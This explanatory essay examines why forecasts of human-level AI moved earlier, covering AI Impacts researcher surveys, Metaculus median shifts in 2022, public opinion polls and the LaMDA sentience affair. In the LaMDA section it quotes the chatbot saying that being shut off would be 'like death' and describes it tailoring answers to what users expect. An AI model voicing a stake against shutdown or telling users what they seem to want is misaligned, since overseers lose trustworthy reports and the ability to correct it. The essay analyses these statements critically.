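AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, fourteen months after the last one closed. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses in ten days. Grace and colleagues found a much larger change this time. The date for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the final 2022 survey figure of 2060, and the date for full automation was 2116, 48 years earlier. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

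AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reported that the forecast date for HLMI had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

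| Survey | Responses | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and it or the excitement about it may explain the thirteen-year change. Question wording is an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions in both years. It had widened the sample from authors at two conferences to authors at five conferences and one journal, but Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the new sample had very similar opinions to the rest. Some other difference between the two groups of respondents could still have contributed, because they were mostly different people.

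Separating the effect of enthusiasm from that of evidence is much harder. ChatGPT attracted enormous publicity, but it also did things that researchers had expected to take years. A researcher who carefully revised a forecast after seeing it write a competent essay might give the same date as one influenced by excited news coverage. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was another substantial improvement. Because nothing was measured between the two surveys, they cannot show how much of the change came before ChatGPT, how much in the first weeks of excitement, and how much after GPT-4.

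Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 to 93. Both shrank by a little over a third. If respondents had reconsidered the obstacles one by one, the two waits would not necessarily have shrunk by similar proportions, since robots that could do plumbing or surgery had not improved as chatbots had. The similar drops weakly suggest a general feeling that everything was closer. That feeling could still be a sensible response to evidence, and two pairs of numbers may match by coincidence.

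The December 2024 survey is some evidence that the 2023 forecasts were more than a passing fashion. It followed the summer in which share prices fell and many companies were disappointed with their generative AI projects. If the 2023 dates had come from a burst of enthusiasm that was now fading, the new dates should have moved back towards 2060, but they were even earlier. However, researchers may stay excited while managers lose interest, and AI systems were still improving, so the later survey cannot show how much of the original thirteen-year shift was justified.

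### Who did not answer

A response rate of 15% leaves out most of the field, which could skew the results if people's views affect whether they reply. Suppose a third of researchers expect HLMI within 20 years and are twice as likely as the others to reply. They will make up half the sample, and the survey's 50% date will be 20 years away even though two-thirds of the field expect HLMI later.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against an unrepresentative sample. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. Nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked up available details about many of the people who had not replied. Women had responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the field. People who had taken their first degree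 in Asia were also less likely to respond. They tended to expect HLMI sooner, so the group's forecast date would have been earlier if they had responded at the same rate as everyone else. Zhang and colleagues had also found this difference in 2019, with Asian graduates' timelines 49% shorter than North American graduates'.

Survey samples may also differ from the field in ways that are harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered were less cited, on average, than those who did not, and more likely to work at universities. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the survey's date is too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)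 warns of the opposite problem, that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These errors might cancel out, but nobody knows how large they are.

Some people declined to take part because of the questions. AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected to the questions about human extinction, but declining also left his HLMI forecast out of the results. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which such objections might have explained about 10% of refusals, but doubts that the true figure is that high.

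The survey's best evidence against a serious bias is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced machines gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample. So activists worried about AI did not produce that result, but the comparison does not test the forecast dates.

A constant bias matters less for the change between 2022 and 2023. If optimists about the pace of AI were always twice as likely to reply, both dates would be too early, but the difference between them could still be roughly right. The bias would have to grow to create a false trend. ChatGPT may have made some people more eager to answer, but the response rate fell only from 17% to 15%. The drop to 10% in 2024 makes the latest comparison less reliable.

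### Forecasts of things that had already happened

AI Impacts also asked about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. These make it possible to check respondents' judgement without waiting for HLMI. In June 2023 Alexander compared the median forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with his own estimate of when AI had reached each milestone. These are some of them:

| Milestone | Reached | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
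|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain its choice of moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* | Not by June 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

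The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast AI progress well. By Alexander's count, AI reached six milestones earlier than they expected and six later, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. Those surveyed in 2022 forecast badly, as AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected, including eight to which they had given less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

Some of the nine milestones had already been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat top professional poker players in 2019, yet respondents in 2022 thought this was five years away. AI Impacts had kept such items so that the list would match the one from 2016, and respondents may have assumed that any milestone on a survey had not yet been reached. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five milestones that no AI had reached when people answered, but that ChatGPT reached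 within four months of the survey's close. Respondents had forecast that these would take between four and ten years.

His count of nine early and none late exaggerates the failure, though. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. He also listed two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from video, as reached when he graded the 2016 forecasts but not when he graded the 2022 ones. The eight surprises are better evidence, because if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving that early, only about three would be expected to.

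Alexander's explanation is Platt's law, a joke named after Charles Platt that advanced AI is always about 30 years away. People with no clear idea when something will happen may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few for something easy, ten for something harder and fifty for something very hard. Six years later, the same number sounds just as reasonable, so their forecast date moves six years further into the future. People whose opinion had not changed would keep the same date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone became three years later, halfway between these two cases.

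By contrast, researchers brought three milestones sharply forward. Their date for proving publishable mathematical theorems went from 2066 to 2037, for matching the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest from 2051 to 2027, and for writing a best-seller from 2046 to 2032. They had clearly noticed progress in mathematics and writing. Yet their HLMI date moved by only two years, although a machine that beats people at every task would have to do all of these things. Few of them seem to have based their HLMI date on the tasks that HLMI includes.

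The researchers were also poor at judging which milestones would come first. Alexander calculated a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 would be no better than chance. He still argued against disregarding the surveys. In his experience, people who hear that nobody knows when AGI will arrive treat this as support for the view they already hold. Some conclude that it must be far off because no one has shown that it is near, and others reason the opposite way. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates, and notes that a government deciding whether to regulate AI is relying on a guess about the future whether or not it consults a survey.

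## Why did the Metaculus date fall in the spring of 2022?

AI Impacts surveyed researchers only once in 2022, so its results can't show when in the year opinions changed. Metaculus forecasters can revise their forecasts at any time. Since January 2020, they had been forecasting when weakly general AI would arrive, defined as a single system that can pass a chat test, a pronoun test, a school mathematics exam and a test on an old video game. In the first half of April 2022, the median date moved about nine years earlier.

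### From 2050 to 2027

The Metaculus date had already moved a long way before the spring of 2022. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it was 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had made a forecast. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that it had dropped to 2036. A reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that it had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. On 18 April, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) put it at 2033. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) recorded the date at intervals until December.

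| Date of reading | Median date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Colbourn, replying to Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Colbourn, replying to Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | New Savanna |
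| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | Metaculus |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

Most of the fall in 2022 came before generative AI became a craze. The date moved about 13 years earlier between the start of April and the middle of June, but only about 17 months earlier between 3 July and 9 December, when Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT came out. It fell again after ChatGPT. On 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the date for weakly general AI was a little over two years away.

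The date moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, but forecasters had not necessarily lost confidence. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that a system would pass the tests by 9 January 2026. None did, so even without any other news, the median should have moved to the date by which the August forecast gave a 62.5% chance, halfway between 25% and 100%. That date was somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030. The median had moved back by most of the 14 months by the last reading in the table, which has no exact date but was taken when the question had 65 more comments than in June.

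### New models

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander connected the April fall with DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, which had all appeared within a few weeks. He was not sure that these results justified such a large change. They seemed to him no more important than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. The expected wait had halved, from about 20 years to about 10. If each of four such developments justified halving the wait, together they would cut 20 years to 15 months.

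The date may have fallen because it had been too late before April. Colbourn suggested that it had risen in 2021 because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4, and fallen again because forecasters saw PaLM as the equivalent. On this account, forecasters had begun to suspect that progress was stalling after GPT-3, and PaLM changed their minds. Alexander also noted that 2033 was not a new extreme, because the forecast had been 2033 in 2020 too. This makes the fall easier to defend, but the earlier rise becomes harder to explain, because a year without a major new model is some evidence of a slowdown but probably not enough to add 15 years.

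Part of the fall also happened too early for PaLM or DALL-E 2 to have caused it. The date had already moved from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2042 just before the April drop.

The timing of the announcements may have made progress look faster than it was. One reader on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, said that announcements tend to cluster before the big machine-learning conferences, though another could not find a conference deadline that matched the timing. If several months of work was announced within two weeks, forecasters should have counted it as several months of progress.

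Not every impressive result had a visible effect. Minerva's large gain on competition mathematics appeared at the end of June, but the median moved slightly later, from 5 March 2029 (on 22 June) to 21 March 2029 (on 3 July). Forecasters may not have had time to react in those few days, and competition mathematics was not one of the question's four tests.

### The wording of the question

Ryan Carey, another reader of Leong's post, warned that the question required one system to do four tasks that AI had almost solved already, and that doing them would not be enough to automate all human work. A forecaster could therefore predict a much earlier date without changing their mind about more powerful AI.

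At least one forecaster did something like this after DeepMind presented Gato in May. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a LessWrong post of 20 May, the forecaster wrote that their main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both language and games. If researchers weren't interested in combining them, AI might be able to pass every test separately for years before one system passed them all. Gato combined the two, which largely removed the doubt. The forecaster, who had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, moved to 2026.

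This was a sensible response to the question as written. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to pass each test by 2028, but expects nobody to combine the abilities in one system until 2034. The forecaster should answer 2034. If a laboratory then shows that it wants to build combined systems, the answer should change to 2028, even if the new system is mediocre at everything. Gato's weak transfer between tasks hardly matters here, though it mattered a great deal for de Freitas's claim about AGI.

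The median fell by three years between 21 April and 19 June, and Gato is an obvious possible cause. But the table has no readings between those dates, so some of the fall may have come before Gato.

Metaculus's stricter question offers a partial check, because it requires different abilities, including assembling a model car. If the weaker question's date had moved only because its four tests were easy to combine, the stricter question's date should have moved much less. According to The Decoder, over roughly the year to spring 2023 the weaker question's date moved from October 2042 to January 2026, and the stricter question's from mid-2057 to October 2031. The wait shrank by about 86% on the weaker question and 76% on the stricter one. The weaker question's wording therefore cannot explain most of that year's change, though it could still explain much of the change in May 2022. The stricter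 question also requires a single unified system, so Gato may have influenced both dates.

### Seventy newcomers

The number of people forecasting on the question also grew quickly. Basil Halperin pointed out under Leong's post that it had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and another reader counted about 60 new forecasters in the last few days. Halperin asked whether the earlier forecasters had changed their minds or whether the newcomers expected AGI sooner, which would be a composition effect.

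To see how large the effect could be, suppose that everyone counted equally, that none of the 284 earlier forecasters changed their minds, and that all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the new median.

1. With 354 forecasts in order of date, the median is at about the 177th.
2. The 70 newcomers fill 70 of the places before it.
3. The other 107 places belong to earlier forecasters.
4. 107 is 38% of 284, so the new median is at the 38th percentile of the old answers.

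Even if all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the median, they could not by themselves have moved an unweighted median past the 38th percentile of the existing forecasts, however extreme their views. If only 50 of them gave earlier dates, the median would move to the 45th percentile.

Even under equal weighting, the composition effect could still have moved the date several years earlier, because the forecasts were very spread out. A few days before Leong's post, when 298 people had made a forecast, the community curve reached 30% in about 2030 and 50% in 2039. A straight line between those points reaches 38% in about 2034, five years before the median.

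Metaculus does not weight everyone equally, however. As Metaculus explains, it keeps only the latest forecast from each person, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the newer ones more weight. The oldest has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The weight of the forecast with rank n is proportional to

e^√n

The site then combines the weighted probability curves and publishes the date at which the combined curve reaches 50%. The weighting is meant to let the forecast respond to news without waiting for hundreds of people to log in. On a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them must make or revise a forecast to change the result substantially. With 354 forecasters, that is about 19 people.

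With 354 forecasters, the newest forecast has 2.8% of the total weight, ten times its equal share. The newest 24 forecasts together have half the weight. If all 70 newcomers forecast after everyone else, the weights are as follows:

| | Share of forecasters | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 284 earlier forecasters | 80% | 13% |
| 70 newcomers | 20% | 87% |

In this case the newcomers almost entirely determine the published median. If the earlier forecasters expect later dates than the newcomers, however much later, the median lies between the 50% and 57% points of the newcomers' combined curve. The limit at the 38th percentile no longer applies, so a composition effect could produce a fall of any size.

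The newcomers' real influence was probably smaller, because earlier forecasters who revised their forecasts in April would also have moved to the recent end of the ranking. But people who have changed their minds have more reason to log in than people who have not, so the published date can move much further than the average opinion of everyone who has answered. A forecaster who read the PaLM paper, found it unsurprising and did nothing would have lost influence as each new forecaster joined.

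Metaculus now also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This hardly affects the weakly general AI question, because it is due to close in 2200 and a forecast on it therefore lasts 18 years.

Halperin noted that in a market where people bet real money, a change in the forecast would be equally informative whether it came from newcomers or from existing forecasters revising their predictions. If newcomers pushed the price too far, existing traders could profit by betting against them, and if they didn't, that would suggest they accepted the new price. Metaculus, which says it is not a prediction market, gives forecasters no such incentive to correct one another. It awards points for accuracy, but on this question only once the tests have been passed.

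The new forecasters may still have been right, and some evidence suggests that experienced forecasters also had early dates. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked for the AGI date that the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. It probably meant the weakly general question, since the stricter one had not yet opened. When the question closed on 26 April, the people answering it expected the top forecasters to say May 2035. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, only about 15 months later than the whole community's date that week. So the early date that summer did not come only from inexperienced users, although experienced forecasters may have been influenced by the same papers and conversations.

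### "Death with Dignity" and the blogs

At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new strategy of "Death With Dignity" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Although the title was an April Fools' joke, his pessimism was sincere. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his view that humanity was very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He thought people should still do what they could to improve the odds of survival.

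Alexander suspected that Yudkowsky's post might have affected the Metaculus date. Many of the site's AI forecasters read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander wrote that many people who had been only moderately panicked a few months before were now very panicked, and he counted himself among the "kind of panicky". But he also pointed out that the post contained little new about timelines. How dangerous AGI would be is a separate question from when it will arrive, so someone could accept everything in the post and still expect AGI in 2060. If the post moved the forecast, it probably did so by frightening people or by drawing more of them to the question.

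The mood was tense. A few days after Google announced PaLM, the LessWrong post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement whose members give money and time to causes including AI safety, to treat the situation as an emergency. Based on a week's papers, the post gave a probability of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. On 10 April the author retracted the call as "rash and ill-conceived", explaining that it had expressed exasperation at the news, but stood by the probability.

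Fifteen years earlier, one person who replied had expected human-level AI to take 60 to 90 years. They shortened this to 40 to 60 years after DeepMind's AlphaGo, and to 15 to 30 after the language model GPT-2. By April 2022 they put most of their probability on the next 2 to 15 years. They said the latest news had reinforced this view but not surprised them. If this person had joined Metaculus that week, the median date would have moved earlier even if the new papers had changed nobody's mind.

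The clearest sign that attention moved the date came the day after Alexander's post. At about 2 p.m. on 19 April, New Savanna recorded a median of November 2032. By 4:42 p.m. it was 14 June 2032, and early the next morning it was 6 February 2032. Evidence about AI that justified a nine-month change is unlikely to have arrived in those hours. More likely, people who had just read about the question were entering forecasts. Few would have been needed, since on the early-April curve a single new forecast with all its probability before the median would have moved the date by seven or eight months.

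Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgements because these seem to outweigh their own evidence. Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question first opens so that early answers don't influence later ones, but this question was more than two years old and everyone could see the forecast. The forecaster who moved to 2026 after Gato admitted to deferring "somewhat to the community". If many people did the same, each fall in the median would have helped cause the next, and the 354 forecasts would have reflected far fewer than 354 independent judgements.

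If panic had been the main cause, though, the date should have moved later again as people calmed down. It had moved later before, by 15 years in the 14 months after August 2020. None of the dated readings after April 2022 is later than 2033. This suggests something more lasting than panic was involved, but not conclusively, because new models kept appearing and could have kept the date early by themselves.

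### What individual histories could show

The published curve combines revisions by earlier forecasters with first forecasts by newcomers. The forecaster counts show that many people joined, but not which dates they gave. A record of each person's forecasts, with the time of every revision, would separate the explanations much better:

| Main cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| New models | Earlier forecasters revise soon after the announcements, including people who rarely follow the blogs |
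| Wording | The largest revisions follow Gato, and the same people change their answers to the stricter question much less |
| Newcomers | Earlier forecasters mostly keep their dates, while newcomers give early ones from the start |
| Mood or copying | Forecasts arrive in bursts after popular posts and cluster around the date on display |

Recalculating the median for only the 284 people who had forecast by March would measure the composition effect directly. But it would miss anyone who changed their mind without returning to the site, and it would not fully separate the effect of evidence from the effect of mood. Yudkowsky's post, PaLM and DALL-E 2 all appeared within a week, and a forecaster who read about all three before revising might not have known which had prompted the revision.

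## What did the public expect, and did generative AI change it?

Unlike Metaculus forecasters, most people had not chosen to follow AI, but in 2018 American adults already expected human-level AI within about ten years. ChatGPT therefore could not have made the public's expected date much earlier, and the main surveys did not include the same AGI question before and after its release. Surveys that did repeat their questions found that people had become more worried.

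### Early dates in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for GovAI, a centre that researches AI policy. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent saw a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

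The researchers' target was harder, since machines had to beat every worker at every task. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that this might explain some of the difference, but that the gap was still large. GovAI's main support for that claim was a 2017 pilot survey of the public, which it described as using the researchers' definition. But the wording it published for the pilot mentions only computers that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being", a much easier target. A study by Toby Walsh, which GovAI also cites, is better evidence. In it, the median expert said 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI said 2039. Non-experts probably expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, but perhaps not by 35 years.

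The answers may also make people's opinions look firmer than they were. Nearly all the quartiles in GovAI's results are close to 30%, 50%, 70%, 88% or 97%, which suggests that respondents chose from a short list of ranges. Someone with no idea might well pick the middle range. If many people did so when asked about the next ten years, the result would be roughly even odds by 2028 even though few respondents had a forecast.

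### The LaMDA affair

In June 2022, a claim that an AI was sentient, meaning it could have experiences such as happiness or suffering, reached a much wider audience than any AGI timeline had. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), published in the Washington Post, reported that Blake Lemoine believed this of LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots out of language models. Lemoine had been testing LaMDA for discriminatory language since the previous autumn. When he brought up religion, its replies mentioned its rights and personhood, and he began asking about those instead.

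In April Lemoine sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Two senior colleagues, including the vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, looked into the claim and rejected it. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. He had spoken to a representative of a congressional committee and invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He later said the chatbot had asked for a lawyer and he had only made the introduction, as Lodewick (2022) reported in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*.

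In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) published his main evidence, a long conversation with the chatbot. He and a colleague had combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but he wrote that they never changed LaMDA's replies. The replies include an interpretation of *Les Misérables*, a fable about a wise owl, and a statement that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me".

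But Lemoine's questions were leading. Near the start he wrote that he assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly is likely to agree with such a prompt whether or not it has feelings. Other replies described things that could not have happened, such as enjoying time with friends and family. Lemoine noticed this too, and asked why LaMDA had claimed to have been in a classroom. LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise.

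When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it had behaved like the robot it thought Tiku wanted. If a "yes" is evidence of sentience but a "no" only reflects how the user treated LaMDA, no answer can count against Lemoine's claim that it was sentient. A program that fits its replies to what the user seems to expect would produce both this conversation and Lemoine's.

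Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". Emily Bender said that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-made text. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics and used to call Lemoine "Google's conscience", read a shortened version of his document and saw a computer program. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’ is ridiculous* that if AI researchers agreed on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google later dismissed Lemoine.

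Even if Lemoine had been right, that would have been little evidence about AGI. A newborn baby can suffer but cannot do anyone's job, while a chess program can beat every human player without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. The coverage tended to conflate sentience with general intelligence. Tiku's article linked talk of consciousness to laboratories trying to surpass human intelligence, and Gabriel spoke of the long-term possibility of "sentient or general AI". Agüera y Arcas rejected Lemoine's claim, but argued in The Economist that week that neural networks were moving towards consciousness, and wrote that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022) opened with the question of whether AI can "come alive", which listeners could easily have taken as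 news about general intelligence.

Lemoine called LaMDA the best research assistant he had ever had, but the one check of its usefulness in the Post's article was unimpressive. Tiku asked it for bold ideas about climate change and got suggestions to take public transport, eat less meat, buy food in bulk and use reusable bags.

The LaMDA affair does not seem to have led many more people to believe that machines are sentient. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports Sentience Institute surveys of 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 different adults in April and May 2023. In 2023, 19% said that some existing AI was sentient, 42% said none was, and 39% were not sure. The answers had not changed significantly since 2021, although LaMDA and ChatGPT had both been in the news in between.

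### Dates after ChatGPT

Anthis and colleagues first asked about AGI in a third survey, in the summer of 2023, so they have no earlier answer to compare it with. Two other polls asked Americans about it that year. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, published *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches* (2023), for which YouGov did the interviewing. The polling company Public First ran the other poll.

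| Survey | Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | 2,000 adults | Machines beat the median person at almost every economic task | Median chance of 54% by 2028 |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | AGI | Median of 2 years |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July 2023 | The same | Human-level AI | Median of 5 years |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Human-level AI (AGI) | 54% of voters said within 5 years |
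| Public First, 2023 | US poll | Human-level AGI | Between 2023 and 2029, on average |

The two 54% figures measure different things. The 2018 figure is the probability that a typical person gave, while the 2023 figure is the share of voters who expected AGI within five years. But both refer to 2028, and comparing them shows no sign of a large change in opinion between 2018 and 2023.

Later polls do not show the public's expected dates moving steadily earlier either. When Public First repeated its poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. In YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), 57% of the 20,810 adults polled on 3 April thought it likely that AI would one day surpass people in intelligence, and 6% thought it already had. In YouGov (2024) the figures were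 44% and 14%, so the combined share fell from 63% to 58%.

The best evidence that public expectations shifted concerns sentient AI. Anthis and colleagues found that people expected it sooner in 2023 than in 2021, but they had changed the wording of that question and advise caution. They kept the same wording for a question about the chance of sentient AI within 100 years, and the average answer rose significantly, to 64%. That rise does not necessarily mean that people thought sentient AI was more likely within the next decade.

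### Definitions and answer scales

Members of the public are probably even more likely than AI researchers to make up a date on the spot, so the wording of the question matters a lot. Anthis and colleagues did not define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence for their respondents. AI researchers often use the first two terms to mean roughly the same thing and expect superintelligence to come later. But the public's median date for AGI was three years earlier than for human-level AI, and the median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence were the same. Some people may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean a slightly better ChatGPT.

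Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. In the spring 2023 survey, 10% of respondents said "never" when asked how many years AI would take to become sentient. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% of the same people said no and 38% chose "not sure", an option the first question did not have. The median of five years therefore includes guesses from people who might have preferred not to guess. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "not sure" on questions about AI, around a fifth of people sometimes choose it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 54% said AGI would come within five years and 24% said it would take longer. Excluding respondents who gave neither answer would raise the 54% to 69%.

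Polls can also make nearly the same opinions look different. Eleven days after YouGov's poll, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults the same question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, but with a finer scale. Of these, 34% thought this highly or extremely likely, and another 22% thought it moderately likely. The total of 56% is close to YouGov's 57%, but counting only the top two answers would have suggested much more doubt. The share who said AI was already more intelligent was 6% for YouGov and 10% for Rethink Priorities. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) reports that this share was 22% in an August poll by Axios and Morning Consult that compared humans and AI directly.

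Asking for a probability instead of a number of years seems to produce later dates, as it did when AI Impacts questioned researchers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median member of the American public gave a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2050. The average probability given for 2060 was 59% among the public and 57% among AI researchers. People surveyed in 2023 expected sentient AI in five years, decades before 2050. The two surveys used different people and definitions, so the question format may not explain the whole difference.

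When the question is concrete enough, the public can even expect slower progress than experts do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The institute published AGI dates for the experts (2050) and superforecasters (2047) but not for the public. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including programming, so anyone who expects the eight-hour tasks to take until 2037 should expect AGI no earlier than that.

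That is much later than the two to five years people gave in 2023, but it does not show that the public has lost confidence in AI, because the question is different and the panel consists largely of unusually engaged volunteers from earlier studies, weighted to match the population. On a question that the institute did repeat, the public's average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.18 in summer 2025 to 7.25 in spring 2026, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Superforecasters' rating changed by 0.39 in the same period.

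### Worry and awareness

Pew has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. AI Impacts lists the results:

| Year | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |

Nearly all the increase in concern came after the 2022 poll. Anthis and colleagues also found that between 2021 and 2023, the share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but reading about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development could also have worried people, even if they had never used a chatbot.

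In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans who were worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

Awareness of the new products spread quickly. Two months after ChatGPT's release, 60% of people in the Monmouth poll had heard of it or something similar. Yet Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) found that adults rated their own knowledge of AI almost the same as they had two years earlier. In March 2023, 42% of Public First's respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 6% said slower. People surprised in this way should forecast human-level AI sooner than before, but those who already expected it within a few years could not move their forecasts much.

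### Does using a chatbot change people's forecasts?

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) surveyed 2,203 American adults online in early April 2023 about their use of AI and their views on AGI. The company's article *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up* (2023) reports that people who regularly used tools such as ChatGPT were more likely than adults in general to be concerned that existing systems could achieve AGI. The article suggests that these users had seen more chatbots make things up and claim to be human.

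The poll questioned each person only once, so it cannot show that using chatbots caused the concern. About two-thirds of adults said they had never used AI tools, and those who had may have tried them because they already thought AI was important. The question also combines a belief with a feeling, so someone who thought ChatGPT was nearly AGI and was delighted about it might not have said they were concerned.

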